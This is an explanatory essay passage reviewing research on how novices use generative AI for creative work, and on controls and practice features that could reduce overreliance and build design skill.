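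The evidence on whether drafting first protects confidence is mixed. The writers in the Penn State experiment and the students who sketched logos showed no clear loss of confidence when they drafted before using AI. But the architecture students also sketched before using DALL-E 3, and their belief in their own creativity still fell relative to the comparison group. Perhaps the writers fared better because the AI worked on their own sentences, while the architecture students saw finished buildings next to their rough sketches. Xiao and colleagues suggest alternating phases with and without AI, so that people work alone more than once.

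Writing the first draft oneself may not be enough to keep a story as creative as unaided work. In *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students*, a randomised trial, 112 students wrote a story in two stages. Some worked alone, some wrote before the AI, some wrote after it, and some worked in parallel with it. Ten trained raters and an AI model scored the stories for creativity. Students who took turns with the AI wrote less creative stories than those who worked alone, whether they went first or second. None of the arrangements raised students' creative self-efficacy. With about 28 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage of one order over the other.

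Writing a draft first can also make people stubborn. Someone who is fond of their own headline may turn down a better one from the AI, which is underreliance.

### When the prompt is the draft

Someone who won't write a whole draft might still write a longer prompt. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people wrote short stories themselves or gave an AI prompts of 3 to 150 words. The longer the prompt, the more the story felt like theirs, until the prompt reached 75 to 100 per cent of the story's intended length.

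Forcing users to write that much would annoy them, so the same researchers tested a gentler method. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) used a gauge that fills as the user types and is full at 150 words. To send a shorter prompt, the user has to fill the rest by holding down a button for up to 60 seconds or moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. A 15-word prompt takes 54 seconds or 203 movements, and a 125-word prompt takes 10 seconds or 38 movements.

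Twenty-nine people wrote one prompt with an ordinary button and one with each version of the gauge, and GPT-4.5 turned every prompt into a story. The median prompt was 35 words with the held button and 49 with the slider, both longer than with the ordinary button. With the gauge, people also felt more ownership of the stories, though the gain was small, and they reported more effort and frustration. Everyone used the ordinary button first, because Joshi and Vogel thought people who had used the gauge might keep writing long prompts without it. With this order, growing familiarity with the task could explain part of the gain.

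In a second experiment with 30 people, the program also suggested ways to expand the prompt whenever the user paused. Prompts grew longer still, but users' sense of ownership did not rise further. Longer prompts may add less to that sense of ownership when the program supplies the ideas. Feeling ownership of a story is also different from judging it well. The researchers did not have anyone rate the stories, so longer prompts may have made people fonder of stories that were no better.

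### Limiting what the AI may change

When a program redraws the whole poster to fix one fault, the teacher has to check everything again, and she may lose the parts she liked. If the program changes only one area, she has a single before-and-after comparison to make, which is much easier for an untrained eye. In the poster experiment by Wen and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT with the HAICo system, four of the 24 participants said that ChatGPT altered things they wanted to keep, and five said that it ignored specific instructions. One participant resorted to typing "do not change the previous elements, only add".

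*AI-Instruments* describes two tools that let users limit what the AI changes. The first breaks an image into cards called fragments, each with a type and a value, such as "style: illustration" or "content: castle". Changing a card changes that aspect of the picture. The cards also show how the software has interpreted the image, which an ordinary generator hides. The second tool is a brush. The user types a change and paints roughly over the area, and a separate model finds the object's exact outline to keep the change inside it. Users can also fill the brush from another picture, so someone who asked for "pink pastel" and got neon could point to the pink they meant. The brush preserves the rest of the picture better, because changing a card regenerates the whole image.

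Twelve people from a large organisation, all weekly users of generative AI, tried an ordinary chat version and then these and two other tools. All twelve said that being able to choose what to change was an advantage over prompting. One liked that the brush could identify a style "even though I cannot articulate the style well". Another thought prompting was faster for getting exactly what they wanted. The study collected opinions about a prototype, and everyone tried the tools in the same order. It did not measure whether people rejected more bad results or felt more capable.

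HAICo uses menus to help users refine their pictures. After a user has chosen an idea and generated a picture, they type a rough request, and the system turns it into named settings with several options each. For a poster with a cow on it, one setting was the cow's role, with options such as "a friendly mascot", "a playful coach" and "a tour guide". Participants needed an average of 1.6 such requests for each idea they refined, compared with 2.9 in ChatGPT. The system preselects the option it predicts will fit best, but participants changed at least one of these defaults in about three-quarters of their refinements. So people do override a default when the alternatives are shown next to it. They may not choose well, though. One participant asked for Mexican-style art, saw "Aztec" among the options, and took it because it seemed "pretty good", though they hadn't known the two were related.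 This participant learned something from the menu, but still had to judge a suggestion in a field they knew little about.

### Keeping decisions fixed through a whole video

Limiting the AI is harder in video, because a decision about the story has to be kept through the script, storyboard, images and editing. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State*, built a tool called VideoMaker that stores such decisions as "seeds". A user who wants a film about a young composer who finds his late mother's tapes gets seeds such as "young composer" and "mother has died". The AI can invent anything the seeds leave open and propose new seeds, but a proposal becomes a seed only when the user accepts it. If "mother has died" restricts the story too much, the user can change it to "mother has been missing for years", and the AI reworks the plot.

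Thirty people aged 18 to 26, with AI video experience ranging from none to frequent use, each made one short video with VideoMaker and another with a plain tool for chatting and generating images and clips. They used the tools in random order and had 30 minutes for each. They rated VideoMaker higher for preserving what they had intended (5.33 out of 7 versus 3.90). They also rated it higher for letting them negotiate how much initiative the AI took (5.33 versus 4.13), but this difference just missed statistical significance.

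Their comments explain the weaker result. Features people had excluded sometimes came back in later shots, and one participant found that "after changing shot B, shot A also changed on its own". An unreliable lock could be worse for a beginner than no lock, because someone who believes a decision is safe has less reason to check it. The comparison also involved the whole system, including a library of story structures and a guide to camera language, so the seeds may account for only part of the benefit. Three experts rated the VideoMaker films as usable rough cuts but did not rate the films from the plain tool, so the study cannot show whether control improved the films.

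### Editing by hand

"Editing" can mean that the AI corrects the person's draft or that the person corrects the AI's. In an experiment that Joshi and Vogel summarise, people felt less ownership when the AI was the writer than when it was the editor, but they still accepted lower pay in exchange for its help.

Correcting the AI's work by hand should still help, because the user has to look closely at each part and can see the effect of her own decisions. Joshi and Vogel also cite Lehmann and colleagues, who found that writers felt more ownership when they inserted AI suggestions into their text themselves than when the program did it. The AI wrote the words in both cases, so inserting them by hand seems to matter.

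But being able to edit does not make up for having contributed little. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students* describes an experiment by McGuire and colleagues (2024) that compared people who wrote poems with an AI and people who edited poems it had already written. The co-writers rated their creative self-efficacy at 4.62 on average and the editors at 3.74. Experts scored the co-written poems 14.70 for creativity and the edited ones 12.53. These figures compare the two groups only with each other, so co-writing may raise confidence, editing may lower it, or both. The results suggest that adjusting a finished poster will do less for the dance teacher's confidence than making one with the program.

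A finished picture is hard to build on anyway. Before designing their sketching tool, Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Inkspire*, spent a day with seven professional designers from a car maker, who complained that generated designs looked "too complete", so that they could only use them or throw them away. Inkspire therefore turns each generated design back into a rough outline and lays it under the user's canvas like an image beneath tracing paper. The user draws over it, and every new stroke produces a new design. A formula sets how strongly the drawing guides the AI:

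G = 7 − 4 × 0.5^(n/3)

Here n is the number of strokes so far. G is 3 before the first stroke, 5 after three strokes and about 6.6 after ten, so the AI has the most freedom at the start. This is good for surprising the user, but it is the opposite of drafting first, because the AI has the most influence while the user's idea is still forming.

Six professional designers and six novices designed a lamp and a chair, one with Inkspire and the other with a simpler tool in which they sketched, wrote a prompt and decided when to generate. These are the averages:

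| Measure | Inkspire | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring many ideas (out of 7) | 5.83 | 3.83 |
| Control over the AI (out of 7) | 5.58 | 4.17 |
| Attributing the design to themselves (out of 7) | 5.25 | 3.67 |
| Strokes drawn | 17.3 | 59.8 |

The differences in ratings were statistically significant except for ownership, although the paper's discussion says that people felt more ownership with Inkspire. They drew less than a third as many strokes, yet felt more in control and took more credit. That suits someone who wants a chair design quickly, but a novice who hopes to learn to draw gets much less practice and may not notice because she feels in control.

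### Switching the AI off

With the AI off, no suggestion can replace a beginner's idea, and she finds out what she can do alone. In *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, people who worked without AI felt the most ownership, while people who worked with it felt the most agency, the sense that they could influence how the work developed. Turning suggestions off therefore has an emotional drawback as well as a practical one, since a beginner may feel more helpless with a blank sheet than with a program she can steer.

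Users who turn suggestions off can also turn them back on with one click. In the experiments on wrong advice, people rarely admitted they didn't know even when the AI's answer appeared only on request, and the chess students who could ask for help at any time improved less than the others. Neither study tested an off switch, but their results suggest that leaving the choice to users protects them only weakly.

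In commercial image generators, Ideogram's Magic Prompt is on by default, while the similar option in Adobe Firefly is off by default. Both settings do less than their names imply, because they control only whether the software rewrites the user's prompt. With rewriting off, the image model still fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, so the teacher's "happy poster" would still come back with people, colours and a layout that she never chose.

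Some products also let users limit what the AI does. *AI-Instruments* mentions the tags in Firefly, which users pick from a side panel to shape the next image, and the motion brushes in the video generator Runway, which apply an effect to the area a user paints. A tag is easier for a beginner to use than an empty prompt box if she recognises the word on it.

### Whether beginners can use the controls

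The main objection to all this is that an override helps only people who are able to use it and confident enough to try. Novices often have neither advantage. The four forms demand quite different things of the dance teacher, however:

| Control | What she would do | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Draft first | Note who comes to the class and what worries them | Her class |
| Limit the reach | Brush over the couple and ask for ordinary people in trainers | Which part is wrong |
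| Edit by hand | Retype the slogan | What she wants to say |
| Edit by hand | Rebalance the title and the picture | Layout |
| Switch off | Start from a blank sheet | Layout, lettering and drawing |

The objection is strongest when using the control takes design skill. The beginners who made charts with ChatGPT could see clutter but usually failed to reduce it. Thirteen of the 30 VideoMaker users said its many modules and specialised terms took some getting used to, and 12 thought the plain tool was better for simple ideas, which would include a poster for a dance class.

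The concern that beginners can't use such controls is weaker where a control relies on knowledge they already have. None of Wen and colleagues' participants had formal training in art or design, yet they used HAICo's menus constantly. Eighteen of the 29 people in Joshi and Vogel's first experiment wrote creatively less than once a month or never, and they still managed to write longer prompts. But nearly all of Wen and colleagues' participants worked in computing. The six novices who tried Inkspire already had moderate drawing experience, and Lin and colleagues did not report the novices' results separately. These studies did not include people who are nervous about both design and software.

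Lack of confidence is harder to design around than lack of skill. People who doubt themselves rely on AI more, as the event planners did, so those who would gain most from turning suggestions off are probably the least likely to do it. In the interviews that Jin and colleagues held before building VideoMaker, two novices wanted the AI to act as a guide and ask them questions when they had no clear direction, while two experienced creators wanted a "senior assistant director" that would point out problems. If a program asks the teacher "Who comes to your class?", her answer is a kind of first draft, and she can give it without finding a setting or believing that she can design.

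We don't yet know whether any of these controls reduces overreliance among beginners. The studies of the four research tools mostly measured how much control, credit or support people felt they had. None compared how many poor suggestions novices accepted with and without the controls.

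## Feedback and practice features that build skill

Manual controls let the dance teacher change her poster, but she still has to work out what needs changing. She could learn this through practice, and software could help her practise instead of doing the work for her.

### What deliberate practice requires

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) lists the conditions under which practice improves performance. Learners have to pay attention and try to do better. The task has to suit what they already know, so that they can start after a brief explanation. They need immediate, informative feedback and have to do the same or similar tasks many times. In deliberate practice, a teacher also chooses exercises that target the learner's weaknesses and decides when to move on to harder ones.

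The psychologists use baseball to illustrate the difference between practice and performance. In a three-hour game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, and only one or two may test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred. Making a poster for a real class is like playing the game, because the teacher makes one poster, needs it by Tuesday, and has good reason to stick with whatever worked last time.

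Ericsson and colleagues also argue that deliberate practice takes effort and isn't enjoyable in itself, so people do it only because they want to improve. That makes it an awkward fit for a program that people open for fun or to finish a job.

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reserve the term "deliberate practice" for training under a well-qualified teacher. They call working on one's weaknesses without such a teacher "purposeful practice", and simply doing the activity "naive practice". By these definitions, a design program with good exercises would probably offer purposeful practice, while making a poster every month is naive practice.

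Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in people's performance is explained by deliberate practice. An earlier meta-analysis estimated 14 per cent, while Ericsson and Harwell got 29 per cent after excluding studies that did not meet their criteria. These figures mostly concern why some people end up better than others after long training, so the dispute has little bearing on the narrower question of whether feedback improves a beginner's layouts.

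### What ordinary generation removes

A program that returns a finished poster removes most of these conditions. The teacher writes the request and the program does the layout, so any feedback she gets is about the program's work. If she generates another poster, she still gets no practice at layout. The new poster may also change the title, picture and colours at once, so she can't tell which change made it better.

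A dance teacher who generates her posters with AI practises only writing requests. AI could also remove an obstacle that Ericsson and colleagues emphasise, the cost of teachers and training materials. She will not hire a design tutor for thirty posters, but she might accept comments from a program she already has.

### Taking the help away

Beginners can come to depend on even excellent feedback. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), which describes an AI system for workplace learning, draws on the education researcher Roy Pea to define scaffolding by the withdrawal of help. If help is never withdrawn, the learner is only performing with a tool. The system withdraws help at one point, and only crudely. When a learner starts an independent attempt, it changes what help they can request for that project, but it does not estimate how competent they are.

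Teachers usually withdraw help gradually, a practice called fading. *From Pilots to Practices* (2025), a review of AI in computing education, describes a sequence from complete worked examples to partly finished problems to independent work. A beginner learning to design posters might study a finished layout with the reasons for its design marked on it, then choose the text sizes for a layout that is otherwise complete, then start from a blank sheet.

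It is hard to know when to take each step. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) notes that human teachers struggle with this too, but that generative AI makes it harder because it adapts to the learner constantly, so some help is always there. The paper suggests focusing less on removing support and more on teaching students to manage their own use of AI. That may suit a student with a tutor, but a novice who cannot judge a layout is poorly placed to judge how much help she needs with it.

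Software could adjust its help based on what learners do. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) presents an AI tutor that increases or reduces its help this way. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) instead tested a tool that requires explanations from novice programmers and holds them to the same standard throughout. The paper leaves open whether the requirements should ease as people improve and whether what they learn lasts for months.

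### Three kinds of feedback on a flawed poster

*VizCrit* comes closest to the dance teacher's situation, because one of the flawed designs that novices had to fix advertised a dance workshop for beginners. The researchers watched nine experienced designers critique novices' work, then added similar marks to a design program. The marks cover hierarchy (which text stands out), alignment, white space and unity (how many fonts, sizes and colours the text uses).

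Fixed rules, not a generative model, produce the marks. To check hierarchy, the program groups the text by height and compares the groups with set thresholds. It reports a fault if nothing stands out or if other text competes with the title. To check unity, it reports a fault if, for example, the text uses more than three fonts or more than three sizes.

The 36 participants were students at the University of California, San Diego, and all but one had little or no design experience. They read a sheet about the four principles, took a test on them and tried out the program. Then they revised a design in which the researchers had planted one fault per principle. Everyone could open short textbook explanations, and 12 people had nothing else. Another 12 also had pointers, neutral marks on their design such as shading that showed how prominent each piece of text was. The remaining 12 had fixes,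 with red boxes around faults and green arrows towards a solution, such as a larger title. They still had to make the changes by hand. Everyone then took the test again.

| Average result | Textbook only | Pointers | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults left in the design | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Creativity score from participants (out of 100) | 65 | 72 | 83 |
| Creativity score from experts (out of 10) | 7.04 | 4.96 | 5.04 |
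| Points gained on applying the principles | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.04 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. People with fixes left fewer faults and gave higher creativity scores than people with the textbook alone. The lower number of faults is unsurprising because the experts counted violations of the same four principles that the program checks.

The participants' creativity score also needs careful interpretation because it comes from a questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work, including enjoyment and whether the result was worth the effort. Someone who liked the program could score high without thinking any better of their own creativity. When participants rated their confidence and ownership directly, the groups did not differ significantly.

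The experts, who belonged to the research team, found no significant difference in creativity, but their average score for the textbook group was two points, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations, higher than for the group with fixes. With 12 people in a group, that could be chance, or the marks could have made the designs tidier and less inventive. There is some support for the second explanation, because many people with pointers noticed a large empty area and thought of filling it, while nobody with fixes did because they were focused on the faults the program had flagged.

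The researchers had predicted that fixes would hinder learning, but the group with fixes gained most on the test. Scores varied so much within each group, however, that none of the three average gains is clearly above zero. Everyone had read about the principles before the first test, which left less to learn from the session. A study of this size would also reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. It therefore found no sign that fixes harm learning, but it provides little assurance that they are harmless. In the test, people had to name principles and find faults in other designs, but not make a new poster without the program.

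People given fixes acted at once on 82 per cent of the feedback they viewed and reflected aloud on 15 per cent. For people given pointers, the figures were 42 and 34 per cent. One participant enlarged a title, saw that the warning was still there, and kept enlarging it without asking whether the warning made sense. Another, who had pointers, found that her larger title still counted as only moderately prominent, but decided, "I'll be satisfied with that."

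The high acceptance rate is not overreliance in itself, since the researchers rated a sample of the fixes as 89 per cent accurate. However, the program checks only what its rules cover, so it could flag the dance teacher's title as too small but would not assess the couple in mid-lift. If she took a clean report to mean the poster was good, she would be worse off than if she had kept looking for problems herself.

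### Explaining what a vague request means

*MusicScaffold* aimed to teach beginners some of the words they lack for describing the music they want to generate. The study began with 60 pupils aged 12 to 14, in two classes at one school. They had one 30-minute lesson a week for four weeks, in which they made music with the song generators Suno and Udio.

The pupils' requests stayed vague. The teacher rated each one from 1, for a bare emotion such as "happy", to 5, for a precise link between a musical feature and a feeling, and 86.6 per cent scored 1 or 2. When pupils disliked a song, 81.3 per cent of their adjustments were attempts to generate another from the same words, and only 1.3 per cent were thoughtful changes to the request or a setting. Most pupils (83 per cent) said they had wanted richer music but did not know what else to adjust.

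The researchers conclude that these tools encourage dependence, but every pupil used them, so the study cannot show that pupils taught another way would have described music better. The low self-efficacy ratings have the same weakness.

For the second study, the researchers built a tool with three roles. As a guide, it turns a request such as "make it sound exciting" into a key, a tempo and other musical features, each with a short reason and a playable sketch. As a coach, it follows each change with a question, such as whether a slower tempo still sounds as bright as the pupil intended. As a partner, it produces the full song from the pupil's choices, which the pupil can accept, reject or refine.

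Nine classes with 270 pupils took part for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned three classes to this tool, three to commercial generators with typed requests, and three to the same generators with sliders for features such as tempo and style.

| Result | Typed requests | Sliders | MusicScaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of requests (1 to 5) | 1.53 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| Range of musical elements (1 to 5) | 1.47 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
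| Adjustments that refined the request | 2.2% | 1.1% | 51.1% |
| Confidence in expressing feelings through music (1 to 5) | 2.01 | 2.37 | 3.60 |

One child, whom the paper calls L, typed "happy song" in the first lesson. L tried a slower tempo, listened, and switched back because the fast one sounded livelier. By the third week L had noticed that sad pieces tended to use a minor key, and by the fourth was asking for a slow jazz ballad in a minor key with a swing rhythm. This looks a lot like purposeful practice, with one change at a time, immediate feedback and another attempt.

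But the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. The tool showed pupils terms such as "C major", so their requests could become more precise even if they hadn't learned the terms. The pupils with sliders chose from fixed options instead of writing free text, so the precision of their requests is hard to compare. Whole classes used each tool, but the statistical tests treated pupils as if the researchers had assigned them individually. Three lively classes could therefore account for part of the advantage.

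The confidence result is also inconsistent. Pupils with MusicScaffold averaged 1.23 points higher than pupils with sliders on a five-point confidence scale, a very large gap with 90 pupils in each group. Yet the paper reports no significant difference between the two (p = 0.93). Either the averages or the test must be wrong, so the study does not establish that explanations raise confidence more than sliders do.

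The paper reports no test without AI after the four weeks, though the researchers could easily have given one. Before the first study, they asked pupils to describe how they would express happiness in music. Asking again at the end of the second study would have shown whether pupils remembered the vocabulary without the tool. The tool also gave as much help in the last lesson as in the first. The researchers suggest adjustable guidance as a future improvement, so they have not yet tested the feature that would make the tool scaffolding in the strict sense.

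### Feedback on artists' own drawings

With feedback tools for drawing, the user still draws. *Artly* describes a system that comments on an illustration the artist provides. The artist collects reference pictures, the program extracts style tags from them, such as "warm tones", and GPT-4o mini uses those tags to comment on aspects such as anatomy and colouring. Artists can open more detailed feedback, including step-by-step instructions, and watch tutorials that one of the researchers recorded.

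Thirty-eight digital artists tried the AI feedback tool for about 30 minutes. Many said it helped them find new directions and weak points in their work. One liked learning how to improve "rather than feel belittled". This matters for practice because people who dread criticism will avoid it. The three who called the feedback unhelpful were two professionals and one advanced artist. One of the professionals thought there was no way to tell whether the AI had understood the artist's vision.

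These are opinions, though, and only six of the 38 considered themselves beginners. The researchers recruited participants from the online following of the artist who recorded the tutorials, so many were probably inclined to like the tool. They did not measure whether anyone drew better afterwards. Half the artists could generate variations of their own drawing as references, and the eight who did looked at the feedback slightly less often. A practice tool that includes a generator may therefore distract people from practising.

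*Artistic Practice Opportunities in CST Evaluations* (2026) followed artists over several weeks as they copied pictures by hand with ArtKrit, a program that gives separate feedback on colour and value (how light or dark each area is). One artist said the separate feedback helped them "dissect" the two. Another tested their own eye, as a sort of game, by finishing part of a simple picture before checking the colours. This gradually reduced the program's help without needing a special feature.

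### Guidance that people resist

People may not use guidance even when it is useful. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* reports interviews and a survey in which artists and hobbyists said they mostly learned to use image generators from online tutorials or by trying things out. The researchers then gave 17 of them a short comic-style tutorial on how generators interpret requests. Each participant did some image tasks with the tutorial and others by experimenting on their own.

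Sixteen of the 17 participants said the tutorial helped them understand how the AI turns text into images. On average, participants were slightly more satisfied with their results when they had the tutorial (3.91 out of 5) than when they didn't (3.36). Yet four resisted using it fully because they feared it would limit their creative instincts, and one said they didn't like being guided in anything "more creative". The tutorial explained how the AI works but didn't teach design, so people might resist layout lessons more or less than they resisted this tutorial.

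The researchers connect this to the "active user paradox", an old finding that people skip instructions and start working even when the instructions would save them effort. They think creative people also do this because they want the work to remain theirs. However, feeling in control was a poor guide to their progress. One participant rated himself "not confused" even though his first attempts to generate a cat contained no cat.

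A practice feature should let people start by making something, then comment on what they have made. Its explanations should be short enough to read without leaving the canvas.

### A practice mode for the poster

Suppose the design program offers the dance teacher a practice mode after she has printed her thirty copies, when mistakes no longer matter. On her last three posters the title, the slogan and the date were all about the same size, so the program suggests practising only visual hierarchy. It gives her the words for a poster about an invented yoga class, with no pictures or colour.

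A beginner designing a poster first arranges the words herself. The program then shades the text by prominence, which shows her that the slogan stands out more than the date. If she corrects this, she moves on to a new poster. If two attempts fail, the program draws an arrow to show that the date should be larger and explains why. One of the designers who helped to develop VizCrit's marks recommended this order, with neutral feedback first and directions only if the problem persists. Moving to a new poster matters because she could otherwise keep adjusting one layout until the warning disappeared, and learn only how to make the warning go away.

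The program gives less help as the beginner improves. At first it shows her a finished example with its reasons. Later it drops the example, then marks her work only after she says she has finished, and finally stops marking it. A simple rule would be to remove one form of help after two clean first attempts in a row and restore it after two faulty ones. If the program wrongly passed one faulty layout in ten, and its errors were independent, it would pass two faulty layouts in a row one time in a hundred. But if the program misses a fault once, it will probably miss it again, so the true rate would be higher.

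A week later, she makes a leaflet for her own class with the AI off and asks two nervous beginners what they notice first and who they think the class is for. They can tell her about the lift, which the program's rules would miss.

The evidence for each step varies a good deal:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Work on one weakness | Long experience in music and sport; untested for novices using design software |
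| Attempt it before seeing any help | Protected confidence in one writing experiment, which did not test skill |
| Get feedback | VizCrit: fixes left fewer faults than textbook text, with no detectable difference in learning |
| Try again on a similar task | Laboratory research on learning; MusicScaffold pupils refined their requests more, but took no test without AI |
| Get less help each round | Established teaching practice; none of these creative tools tested it |
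| Make a piece alone | Researchers have used such tests in mathematics and writing, but not with these creative tools |

The whole sequence is therefore a reasonable but untested design. Its weakest points are gradually withdrawing help and having the learner make a piece alone, the two steps that distinguish learning from getting help.

### People who want the poster and not the skill

Many users will not care about building design skill. A yoga teacher making a poster wants people to come to her class, and hours spent on the poster will not bring them in. Even in the VizCrit study, which told novices to treat the task as a chance to learn, one participant wanted to click on a design principle and have the program apply it. That is reasonable for someone who makes one poster a year.

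A beginner who is given a fix could still learn a little if the program also gave its reason. An explanation such as "I made the date larger because people need it first" takes two seconds to read. The VizCrit results suggest that a beginner would not lose much by getting the solution, at least in one session.

The objection is weaker for someone who makes a poster every month. Even if the program does all the production, she still has to decide whether to accept the result, which takes only a small part of a designer's skill. She needs to judge what a reader notices first and whether the picture suits the audience. That doesn't take ten years to learn, and a few short sessions might be enough, though no experiment has measured how many are needed.

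People can also change their minds about what they want. Pupils who used MusicScaffold could listen to classmates' music after school and guess the requests that produced it. Their voluntary participation more than doubled over four weeks, while participation stayed flat among pupils who typed requests into ordinary generators. Novelty may explain some of this difference, but the result suggests that practice need not be a chore when people can hear themselves improving.

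If the program only asks the teacher whether she wants to practise, she has no reason to say yes, because as a novice she may not see the fault in her posters. The program could instead show her last three posters side by side, shade the dates to show how faint they are, and ask whether she would like to spend ten minutes working on that.
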